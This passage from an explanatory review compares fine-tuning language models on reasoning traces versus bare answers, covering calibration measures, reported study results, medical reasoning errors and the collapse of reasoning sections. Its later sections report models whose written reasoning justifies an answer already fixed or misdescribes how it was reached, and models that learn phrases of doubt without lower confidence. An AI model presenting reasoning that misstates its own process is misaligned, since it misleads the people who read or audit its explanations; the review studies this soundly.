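Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of predictions in group *m*. A perfectly calibrated student scores 0. Suppose 100 predictions fall into two groups:

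| Confidence group | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 90–100% | 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.11, but over all 100 predictions, mean confidence (0.79) exceeds accuracy (0.72) by only 0.07. The overall difference is smaller because the student is underconfident in one group and overconfident in the other, so the errors partly cancel. ECE cannot be smaller than the overall difference, and the two are equal when a student is overconfident in every group.

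A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence. A student that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence has an ECE of 0, but nobody can use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Studies of confidence measure how reliably correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones using ROC-AUC, often called AUROC, which the dementia study also used to measure ranking.

### Three ways to read confidence

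*Token probability* is the probability the model assigns to its answer when generating it. *Agreement* is the share of sampled responses that reach the most common answer, so if 7 out of 10 responses reach it, the confidence is 70%. *Stated confidence* is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, as a number or in words such as "somewhat high". In a variant, researchers ask the model whether its answer is correct and measure the probability it assigns to "yes".

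Stated confidence is easy to collect but sensitive to the form of the question. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six models of 4 to 70 billion parameters the same answers twice, once as the model's own reply and once in the user's message. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own.

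For an answer-only student, token probability and agreement measure nearly the same thing. If it gives 19 a probability of 0.6 in the muffin problem, about six in ten samples will be 19. With a reasoning-first student, they can be far apart. Suppose it subtracts correctly in six attempts out of ten and writes "24 − 5 = 18" in the other four. Each time, it then copies its own result with a probability close to 1. The overall probability of an answer *a* to a problem *x* is a sum over all the reasoning texts *r* that the student might write:

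$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,r)$$

The token probability of the answer gives only the last factor, the probability of the answer given a single chain of reasoning *r*. It measures how well the answer fits that reasoning, but doesn't account for the chance that the reasoning is wrong. Agreement among sampled answers estimates the whole sum over chains of reasoning.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested this explanation on models that answer questions about images. The researchers took 3,900 responses in which the reasoning mentioned the final answer, masked every mention, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. They scored these probabilities by how well they ranked correct answers above wrong ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.14 with the reasoning intact and 0.48 with the answer masked, close to the 0.50 without reasoning.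 Masking the same number of random tokens raised the score only to 0.21. Most of the distortion therefore came from the answer's presence in the text.

Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, measured uncertainty on reading questions with four options, using a scale from 0 bits (complete certainty) to 2 bits (an even spread over the options). After DeepSeek-V3.1 had reasoned, its average uncertainty was only 0.001 bits, although its accuracy was 0.7 points lower than without reasoning. Many of its reasoning traces had already named an option as correct.

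Agreement can also assign low confidence to a correct answer. If the right answer appears in four samples out of ten and six different wrong answers appear once each, the right answer wins the vote with a confidence of only 40%. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured agreement in models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, reasoning made them underconfident.

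### Calibration on 18 tasks

Zhu and colleagues compared training on reasoning with training on answers alone on 18 datasets, measuring both accuracy and calibration. They used agreement among ten samples as the measure of confidence. Training on reasoning gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than answer-only training on 12 of the 18 datasets. The table gives ECE for the five datasets with the largest improvements. The untrained model had a few solved examples in its prompt.

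| Dataset | Untrained, direct answer | Untrained, reasoning | Answer-only training | Reasoning-first training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.180 | 0.082 | 0.581 | 0.037 |
| MultiArith | 0.215 | 0.251 | 0.612 | 0.057 |
| ASDiv | 0.077 | 0.054 | 0.501 | 0.063 |
| SVAMP | 0.082 | 0.039 | 0.525 | 0.041 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.057 | 0.100 | 0.313 | 0.096 |
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.506 | 0.059 |

Answer-only training made calibration much worse here, raising mean ECE to about four times that of the untrained model. Reasoning-first training avoided this increase, and on three of the five datasets the student was better calibrated than the untrained model with reasoning. Four of the five datasets are the arithmetic ones, where the accuracy gains were also largest.

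Across all 18, the two gains rise together. With ΔECE as the fall in ECE and ΔAcc as the rise in accuracy, both relative to answer-only training, the best-fitting line is

$$\Delta\mathrm{ECE}=0.748\,\Delta\mathrm{Acc}+0.046$$

with a correlation of 0.97. Zhu and colleagues attribute both gains to task difficulty.

### How higher accuracy lowers ECE

Much of this pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that ECE can fall just because accuracy rises. Suppose two student models give every answer 90% confidence. One is right 40% of the time, so its ECE is 0.50. The other is right 85% of the time, so its ECE is 0.05. The second model's ECE is ten times lower, but neither model's confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

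For students that are overconfident in every group, ECE is mean confidence minus accuracy, which gives

$$\text{fall in ECE}=\text{rise in accuracy}-\text{rise in mean confidence}$$

If training on reasoning did not change mean confidence on any of the 18 datasets, they would lie exactly on a line with slope 1 and intercept 0, and the correlation would be perfect. The high correlation that Zhu and colleagues found is therefore not evidence that this training improved confidence.

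The slope and intercept are more informative. Subtracting the fitted line from the rise in accuracy gives the change in mean confidence that it implies:

$$\text{rise in mean confidence}\approx 0.252\,\Delta\mathrm{Acc}-0.046$$

The line implies that confidence falls by about 5 points where reasoning leaves accuracy unchanged and rises by about 8 where accuracy rises by 50. So reasoning may have slightly reduced overconfidence on the easier tasks, where it did not change accuracy, while the large gains on arithmetic came from getting more answers right.

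The dataset counts support a small but real effect. Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 datasets and ECE improved on 12, so calibration improved on at least five datasets where accuracy fell, which higher accuracy can't explain. Some of the changes are tiny, though. On CR, a dataset of product reviews, accuracy fell by 0.2 points and ECE improved by 0.003.

On GSM8K, the fall in ECE was 0.544 and the rise in accuracy 0.509. If both students were overconfident in every group, mean confidence fell by only 3.5 points. That assumption is doubtful for a reasoning-first student with an ECE of 0.037, which may be underconfident in places, but the published figures set a limit without it. The answer-only student's mean confidence was at most 0.581 above its accuracy. The reasoning-first student's was at most 0.037 below its own accuracy, which was 0.509 higher. Mean confidence therefore fell by no more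 than

$$0.581+0.037-0.509=0.109$$

or about 11 points, against an accuracy gain of 51.

Better training settings left the accuracy gain on GSM8K unchanged but cut the calibration gain to 0.394. If the students were overconfident throughout, the reasoning-first student was now about 11 points more confident than the answer-only one. The original settings probably caused some of the damage seen with answer-only training.

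The same pattern appears without fine-tuning. When Zhu and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to answer with and without reasoning, the gains in accuracy and calibration lay close to a line, with a correlation of 0.96 and a slope of 0.41. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes a similar effect in reinforcement learning with a 4-billion-parameter model, where higher accuracy "mechanically reduced the confidence-accuracy gap" but did not fix the underlying problem.

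### Measures that isolate confidence

Researchers can separate the two effects by reporting mean confidence next to accuracy. The most direct check is confidence on wrong answers, which should fall if a student has become better at detecting its own errors. It is better to compare the two students only on questions they both get wrong, because the errors that remain after an accuracy gain tend to be on harder questions. AUROC also helps, since it stays at 0.5 for any student that gives every answer the same confidence.

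The Brier score, another common measure, has the same problem. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the two students that are always 90% confident, the score falls from 0.49 to 0.13 as accuracy rises from 40% to 85%.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports enough measures to try some of these checks. It compares Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a model of the same size and design that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, mostly long reasoning traces. Both models reasoned, answered and then stated their confidence. Each cell lists the Instruct model first. The mean-confidence column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the true mean if the model is overconfident in every group and is an upper limit otherwise.

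| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence, at most | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11% → 47% | 0.760 → 0.342 | 87% → 81% | 0.67 → 0.85 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 36% → 54% | 0.469 → 0.244 | 83% → 78% | 0.64 → 0.74 |
| Mixed university subjects (SuperGPQA) | 29% → 41% | 0.514 → 0.386 | 81% → 79% | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Logic puzzles (LiveBench) | 38% → 59% | 0.540 → 0.265 | 92% → 85% | 0.49 → 0.77 |

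On all four tests, most of the fall in ECE matches the rise in accuracy, while stated confidence hardly changed and stayed far too high. But AUROC also rose on all four, by a lot on mathematics and logic, so the trace-trained model's confidence distinguished better between right and wrong answers. ECE alone would not have separated this improvement from the effects of higher accuracy.

The advantage disappeared on factual questions, where reasoning can't supply a missing fact. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, accuracy stayed at about 6%, ECE rose from 0.625 to 0.719, and AUROC barely changed. Across this set and a similar one, the trace-trained model declined only 102 questions, while the Instruct model declined 1,136. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on the questions each model attempted, so the Instruct model may look better partly because it skipped the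 ones it was most likely to get wrong. Even so, the trace-trained model was less reliable, because it declined fewer questions without getting more right.

Neither of these models is a student trained on answers alone, and both are larger than most student models in fine-tuning studies. The comparison shows how training on long traces differs from ordinary instruction tuning, which tends to damage calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the ECE of token probabilities rose from 0.04 in the base version of Qwen3-4B to 0.24 in the instruction-tuned version, and from 0.07 to 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) cites several earlier studies with the same result.

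### Why answer-only training might inflate confidence

Zhu and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why answer-only training did so much damage. Once a student gets a training question right, it can still lower its loss by giving the right answer a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9. When the target is a single number or letter, it has no other way to do so, and training keeps pushing the probability up. When the target starts with reasoning, the student can also lower its loss on many other tokens, which may keep training from inflating the answer's probability. The ECE results can't confirm this hypothesis because they mostly reflect accuracy.

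Nakkiran and colleagues propose a theory that helps explain when miscalibration should arise. Suppose a model gives some kind of answer 70% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. It could lower its loss on new text by reducing that probability. Training should therefore remove such errors, as long as the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end on each answer. A model that answers directly can often do this, but one that reasons first may not be able to until it has worked through the steps.

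On this theory, training on answers alone should produce good calibration, provided the student keeps seeing new questions. If questions repeat, it can memorise the answers and drive its training loss towards zero while its accuracy on new questions lags behind. The arithmetic results fit this explanation, because the GSM8K training records repeated many problems and Zhu and colleagues trained on them for three epochs. They note that seeing several solutions to one problem may further limit the inflation of confidence in a reasoning-first student. A run with one record per problem and a single epoch would show how much of the damage to calibration comes from repetition.

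Answer-only training doesn't always raise confidence, either. Haj Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on 4,800 reading questions in Arabic dialects, training them to output only the number of the correct option, then tested them in six other languages. The uncertainty of Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose by 0.42 bits on average and by 1.05 bits in Amharic, while the probability of the correct option hardly changed. The group used low-rank adapters, which change a model less than the full fine-tuning in the 18-dataset study, and testing in new languages leaves less room for memorised answers.

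### Overconfidence from reasoning at test time

Two papers from 2026 report that reasoning makes models overconfident, which seems to contradict the results on the 18 datasets. But both mainly vary whether a model reasons when it answers, rather than what it is trained on, so they don't test the effect of the training target.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions under four different instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. The model then stated its confidence. They conclude that moderate reasoning can raise confidence faster than accuracy. The mean confidence below is their accuracy figure plus the overall gap between confidence and accuracy.

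| Reasoning | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 95% | 0.49 | 0.044 |
| Brief | 73% | 98% | 0.25 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65% | 99% | 0.34 | 0.050 |
| Extensive | 74% | 98% | 0.25 | 0.015 |

The published ECE figures can't be right, since ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. The gap is more believable, and by that measure the model was most overconfident when it didn't reason. It was almost certain of its answers under all four instructions, and reasoning mainly improved its accuracy. This reading is tentative because only 42% of the responses contained a usable answer and confidence rating. In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" mean that all C are A. It wrongly said yes with full confidence, both directly and after brief reasoning.

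The image study by Welch and colleagues is much stronger. They tested four models on four datasets, with and without reasoning. Reasoning worsened the ECE of token probabilities in 13 of the 16 combinations and improved the ECE of agreement in all 16. The results for OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, are especially useful because reasoning lowered accuracy for all four models. Each cell gives the score without reasoning first. Accuracy is measured on the most common of ten answers.

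| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 39.0% → 37.0% | 0.349 → 0.410 | 0.450 → 0.352 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.0% → 54.1% | 0.199 → 0.270 | 0.227 → 0.217 |
| InternVL3-9B | 55.4% → 47.2% | 0.061 → 0.194 | 0.223 → 0.202 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.1% → 52.9% | 0.213 → 0.358 | 0.310 → 0.304 |

Here the improvement in agreement between confidence and accuracy can't come from higher accuracy. Sampled chains of reasoning evidently disagreed more often when the model was likely to be wrong, or at least more often overall, which corrected some of its overconfidence. This is better evidence of a real benefit than Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic results, although three of the four improvements are small.

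Token probabilities, by contrast, became less well calibrated, and not only because accuracy fell. On MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 64% to 70%, but the ECE of its token probabilities also rose slightly, from 0.214 to 0.224. Across the datasets, these probabilities went up for wrong answers as well as right ones. The calibration of the models' self-reported confidence improved on MathVista but got worse on OK-VQA.

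The disagreement with Zhu and colleagues therefore comes largely from how each group measured confidence. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement, which improved in both studies. If they had used token probabilities, the reasoning-first student might well have looked worse calibrated than the answer-only student on many tasks, even with the same answers.

Welch and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that its developers had trained to reason. On OK-VQA, its ECE was 0.341 for token probabilities and 0.180 for agreement, compared with 0.199 and 0.227 for the version without reasoning. The reasoning version was therefore worse calibrated by token probabilities but better calibrated by agreement, the same pattern as when the reasoning came from a prompt. However, the developers changed much more than the training target, and neither version is a student trained on answers alone.

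A cautious tone in the reasoning isn't a reliable substitute for these measures. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 traces for mathematics and science. After fine-tuning, the models expressed more hesitation and self-questioning, but their internal confidence was no lower. They had learned the phrases of doubt along with the rest of the style, much as small student models learn to write "Correct" next to a wrong calculation.

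### The missing test on unfamiliar questions

Zhu and colleagues appear to have made the only direct comparison of calibration after answer-only and reasoning-first fine-tuning. They tested models from 2023 on the kinds of question used in training. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison on questions from a different source, where confidence matters most because accuracy is hardest to predict.

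Several recent studies measure confidence or calibration in models trained to reason, but none includes a model trained on answers alone for comparison. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same reasoning problems: fine-tuning on long traces, reinforcement learning, and learning from a teacher's feedback on the student's own responses. All three resulting models reason before they answer. *Know When You're Wrong* reports that supervised fine-tuning can restore good calibration after reinforcement learning has damaged it, but its mathematics targets also contain reasoning.

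Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that reasoning models state only a few confidence values, all of them high, and that reinforcement learning doesn't change this. To train confidence directly, they add a stage of fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect responses before reinforcement learning. The loss covers the stated confidence in every response but the reasoning only in the correct ones, so the model can learn to state low confidence without learning to imitate bad reasoning. This stage lowered calibration error on 16 benchmarks at about the same accuracy. A developer who needs trustworthy confidence may gain more from such training than from the choice between reasoning and bare answers.

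The Bangla experiment shows how misleading a comparison on unfamiliar questions could be if it reported only ECE. Suppose that both Qwen students had a mean confidence of 80% everywhere and were overconfident in every group. Their real accuracies would then give these results:

| Test | Answer-only accuracy | Reasoning-first accuracy | Answer-only ECE | Reasoning-first ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
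| In-domain | 49.5% | 47.4% | 0.305 | 0.326 |
| External | 46.5% | 66.7% | 0.335 | 0.133 |

Reasoning would seem to have greatly changed calibration on the external problems, although the assumed confidence is the same throughout. To find a real difference, an experimenter would have to sample several answers per problem from both students and compare their confidence on the external problems that both got wrong.

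## What fine-tuned models write, and when they stop reasoning

Accuracy and calibration describe a student model's answers, but people also use its reasoning. A pupil may learn from the steps a model shows, a doctor may check its argument, and developers often train new models on the reasoning of old ones. Training on reasoning can raise accuracy without making the steps more reliable, and in medicine it has made them much less reliable. Training on answers alone may cause a model that used to reason before answering to stop doing so.

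### Human grading of the Bangla solutions

Ali and Hossain graded a sample of responses from their in-domain test by hand, 130 from untuned and reasoning-first models and 50 from answer-only models. They graded the final answer and scored seven other criteria from 0 to 2: arithmetic, logic, use of the facts in the problem, agreement between reasoning and answer, completeness, fluency in Bangla and language mixing. They graded independently, and an outside expert in Bangla mathematics settled their disagreements. Their original grades agreed closely, with Cohen's kappa between 0.76 and 1.00 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

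| Criterion | Untuned | Reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct arithmetic | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| Valid logic | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Use of the facts in the problem | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| Agreement between reasoning and answer | 1.54 | 1.51 |
| Completeness | 1.68 | 1.43 |
| Fluent Bangla | 0.00 | 1.68 |
| Staying in Bangla | 0.00 | 1.78 |

None of the first four differences was statistically significant. Completeness was significantly better in the untuned responses, probably because they were longer. The large change was in language, since across the full test 99% of untuned responses were mostly in English, while 92% of reasoning-first responses were mostly in Bangla. The switch to Bangla matters a great deal to a Bangladeshi pupil, but it isn't evidence that the mathematics improved.

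The study could easily have missed an improvement, though. Ali and Hossain balanced the sample between right and wrong answers, so both kinds of model were right in about half of the sampled responses. On the full test, Qwen's accuracy rose from 37% to 47% after training on reasoning. A balanced sample would mostly hide any better reasoning behind those extra correct answers. The graders could also usually tell from a response's language which model had written it.

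Of the untuned and reasoning-first responses together, 34.6% had a right answer with sound reasoning and 15.4% had a right answer with invalid reasoning. Half of the answers were right, so about 31% of the right answers came with invalid reasoning, though the paper sometimes mistakenly gives this share as 15.4%. Reasoning counted as sound only if it got full marks for logic, arithmetic and agreement with the answer.

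Only 1.5% of responses combined sound reasoning with a wrong answer. Similarly, the errors that Zhu and colleagues collected rarely contradicted the reasoning before them. But *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports that models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, trained on correct reasoning, often wrote correct reasoning and then a wrong answer. The smaller model did this in up to 95% of samples on one dataset and in at most 5.5% on another.

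### Longer responses and better answers

The reasoning-first Bangla students wrote shorter solutions than the untuned models did, but students of teachers that produce long traces write longer ones. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared six students trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models to see whether the models wrote more on problems that took people longer to solve.

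The correlation between reasoning length and human solving time was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.53 for the ordinary models and 0.34 for the students. The students also used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the ordinary models. Hu and colleagues conclude that students multiply their usual length by a fixed factor regardless of difficulty. But they fitted that factor to each model's average, which can't show what happens on individual problems. The weaker correlation with human times is better evidence that the students allocated their extra tokens poorly.

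The students wrote at length, but they were also more accurate than the ordinary models. Their average accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 85.7%, and on syllogisms it was 96.4%, compared with 83.9%.

### Better medical answers with worse steps

But higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better reasoning steps. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a DeepSeek-V3.2 teacher's 20,356 solutions to medical exam questions. They then compared the trained model with the untuned one on 1,273 new questions. Both models reasoned before answering.

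Another model, Kimi-K2.6, graded the reasoning in one response per question, which was split into steps at numbered lines or paragraphs. It labelled the steps one at a time as correct, wrong or uncertain. For each step, it was given the question, the options and the correct answer, but not the rest of the response, and was instructed to judge only the facts and ignore tone and confidence. The error rate excludes uncertain steps, and a step with several claims counts as wrong if any of them is wrong.

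| Measure | Untuned | Trained on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single answer | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy, most common of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Steps with a factual error | 30.6% | 50.3% |

The teacher's error rate was 17.3%, so copying the teacher's mistakes does not fully explain the student's errors. In one case, both models chose the right option, but the trained one confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

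Two clinical experts checked 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. One found an increase from 23% to 36%, and the other from 24% to 37%. The exact rates depend on the judge, but the increase remained when Kimi-K2.6 couldn't see the correct answer and when the researchers rewrote each model's steps in the other's style.

The answers could improve because choosing an option requires much less knowledge than explaining it. Training corrected 159 wrong majority answers and made 40 right ones wrong. In 123 of the 159, the correct option was already the untuned model's second most common answer. Training mostly moved votes between options the model was already choosing, and a correct letter doesn't show that every medical claim in the reasoning is true.

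Part of the damage came from the 4.3% of training solutions for which the teacher had seen the correct option and reasoned towards it, a practice that Lee and colleagues found harmful in mathematics. Removing these solutions reduced the increase in errors by about a quarter, from 16.0 to 11.8 points, on a subset of 500 questions.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with other students and subjects. The medical rows below use 500 questions and one response per question.

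| Student and test | Accuracy | Steps with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, medicine | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, medicine | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, medicine | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, school science (ARC-Challenge) | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic (GSM8K) | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |

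They argue that the risk is greatest when a short answer confirms little of a long explanation and the student can imitate an expert's style without having the expert's knowledge. Mistral started out weak, so training also taught it medicine it didn't know. The science explanations were short and closely tied to the answer. In arithmetic, the teacher's steps contained more errors than the untuned student's. This account fits the table, but one weak model and one easy test are weak evidence for it. The audit also has no student trained only on answers, so it shows only how imitation changed the reasoning of a model that already reasoned.

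### Whether the answer came first

The student may make the extra errors because it picks an option immediately and then writes whatever seems to support it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls it "post-hoc reasoning" when a model settles on its answer before the chain of thought begins.

Jiang and colleagues tested for it by cutting responses short. They first had each model write a full response and noted its final option, right or wrong. They then cut the response before the first step, added "The answer is (" and measured the probability the model gave each letter. They repeated this after each step, up to the tenth.

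| Measure | Untuned | Trained on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the eventual answer before any reasoning | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Average number of steps before the answer settled | 1.35 | 1.69 |
| Lowest probability of the eventual answer along the way | 0.69 | 0.49 |

After training, the probabilities fell and the answer settled later. If training had made the student more inclined to decide first and justify later, the reverse should have happened, so the result rules out a general shift towards post-hoc reasoning as the cause of the extra errors. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) also found that models trained on a teacher's reasoning often changed their answers after reasoning, while instruction-tuned models did so less.

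But the test doesn't show that the reasoning usually determined the answer. With four options, 0.64 is far above the 0.25 of a blind guess, and the average could combine many questions on which the student was nearly certain with others on which it was undecided. The answer also stopped changing after fewer than two steps on average, while the responses in the main audit had about seven. Many later steps probably justified an answer that was already fixed.

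The fall from 0.75 to 0.64 may also have little to do with reasoning. Reasoning-first targets never train a student to answer straight after the question, so the student may have become worse at this. The test also cannot show whether the text describes how the model reached its answer. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* gives cases in which the text influenced the answer but misdescribed the reasoning behind it.

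### How quickly reasoning can disappear

Fine-tuning can also remove reasoning from a model that already has it. Twist and colleagues call this reasoning-trace collapse. They studied it in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B, Nemotron-7B and the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using chemistry targets that explained each answer but contained no reasoning trace.

They sorted responses into four groups by format:

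- **Valid:** the thinking section is complete and contains text.
- **Empty:** the markers are there with nothing between them.
- **Missing:** there is no thinking section.
- **Truncated:** the section starts but never closes.

A valid section in this sense may still contain bad reasoning. Twist and colleagues also calculated accuracy on the valid responses alone, which helps distinguish a model that reasons badly from one that has stopped reasoning.

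Before training, Qwen3-8B produced valid reasoning on 73% of chemistry questions. That share fell to about 10% after 400 of the 2,000 weight updates and to zero by update 700. The table shows the chemistry results for each model's default format and for masking, where the loss skips the empty thinking section.

| Model | Valid reasoning: before | Ordinary training | Masked | Accuracy: before | Ordinary training | Masked |
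|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 0% | 81% | 29% | 54% | 43% |
| Llama (R1-distilled) | 57% | 0% | 62% | 32% | 54% | 42% |
| Nemotron-7B | 73% | 0% | 75% | 34% | 54% | 44% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 84% | 59% | 62% | 24% | 20% | 21% |

For three of the models, chemistry accuracy rose by about 20 points or more while valid reasoning disappeared. A developer who tracked only that score would have thought the training had succeeded, but performance suffered elsewhere. Qwen3-8B, for example, became less accurate on GSM8K. When it still reasoned there, the quality was nearly unchanged, with GPT-5-mini judging 94 of 100 sampled traces correct before training and 92 of 100 afterwards.

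Masking works because the loss no longer trains the model to write an empty reasoning section. The empty section stays in the training text, and the model learns from the reply that follows it. At inference, the model can still fill the section with reasoning.

In the three models that collapsed, masked training gave lower chemistry accuracy than ordinary training. For Qwen3-8B, unfinished responses may account for most of the difference. The masked version failed to close its thinking section on 18% of questions. When it produced valid reasoning, it was right 52.5% of the time, close to the 54% from ordinary training. The questions it didn't finish may have been harder, so getting it to finish them might not recover the whole difference.

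Omitting the thinking section from the training text helped one model and hurt another. Qwen3-8B kept valid reasoning on 96% of GSM8K problems without the section, compared with 60% when the text included an empty one. For the Llama model, omitting the section reduced valid reasoning from 100% to 59%. In both cases, the model's default format did more harm.

None of the remedies worked well for Olmo. Its valid reasoning on GSM8K fell from nearly 100% to 45% after ordinary training, and masking raised that only to 69%. Training on reasoning written by GPT-5-mini, which preserved valid reasoning well in the other three models, left it at 22%. Most of Olmo's unfinished GSM8K responses stopped well short of the length limit, so a larger token budget would not have helped.

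### Training on the decision alone

A target with no explanation at all is a harsher test. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Speaking is right at only about 13% of points. They report macro-F1, which weights both decisions equally.

| Training | Decides directly | Reasons first |
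|---|---|---|
| None | 0.096 | 0.536 |
| Decision alone | 0.620 | 0.367 |
| Decision, with the model's own reasoning masked | Not reported | 0.455 |

Without reasoning, the untuned model chose to speak at almost every point. Training on the decision alone produced the best classifier, raising the score without reasoning from 0.096 to 0.620, but it damaged the model's reasoning mode, where the score fell from 0.536 to 0.367. Prompting the model to reason lowered the score further. The test set is small, since the published error rates for Qwen3-8B imply that only 38 of its 400 points called for speaking, but changes this large are hard to attribute to chance.

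In the masked alternative, Mendi and Bent kept the untuned model's own reasoning in the training text but applied the loss only to the decision after it. The student kept reasoning in about 99% of cases, but its decisions did not improve. To avoid reasoning written with the answer in view, they had used only examples the model already got right, so the training data included none that it got wrong. Reinforcement learning didn't help much either. When every sampled response to a prompt made the same mistake, all earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from that prompt.

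In this task, the reasoning seems to have come before the decision. Mendi and Bent trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the decision from the network's internal activity. Before the untuned model had reasoned, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.66, hardly better than the 0.63 possible from the words of the conversation alone. The probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.66 through three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.98 at the end. For the student trained on decisions alone, it was already 0.997 before the student wrote anything. This test used shortened conversations. With full ones, early predictions were somewhat better.

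Their other experiment suggests that tests that cut reasoning short can overstate how much a model relies on the missing part. Cutting the untuned model's reasoning in half changed 28% of its decisions, but replacing all of the reasoning with neutral text of the same length changed 40%. Any disruption pushed the model towards its default of speaking at every point. The difference, about 13 points, is a fairer measure because it shows the effect of keeping half of the real reasoning. The medical test had no such control, so the interruption itself may also have caused some of the movement in its probabilities.

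### What readable reasoning is worth

Students trained only on answers write no reasoning, so in the Bangla study they scored 0 on every criterion for it. When such a student gets a problem wrong, a teacher can't tell whether it misread the question or made an arithmetic mistake.

Written steps make that possible only if someone checks them, and some steps are much harder to check than others. A calculator can catch a bad multiplication, but it takes a doctor to catch a false claim about kidney function. Even the two experts in the medical audit gave different labels to 18% of the steps.

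Hedging words such as "may" and "likely" were only slightly more common after the medical training than before it, although the share of wrong steps rose by nearly two thirds. Within a response, steps with these words were more often wrong, so readers could still use hedging to pick out weaker steps, but not to tell that the response as a whole had become less reliable.

Even on questions that both the untuned and the trained model answered correctly, the share of wrong reasoning steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5% after training. Developers who keep only reasoning with a correct final answer would therefore pass many of these errors on to the next student model. The trained medical model is better for someone who needs only the option letter, but the untuned model may be safer, despite its lower accuracy, for someone who will read the explanations or train on them.

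A separate-task student can also explain its answers, but Chen and colleagues note that these explanations disagree with the answer more often than reasoning written before the answer does.
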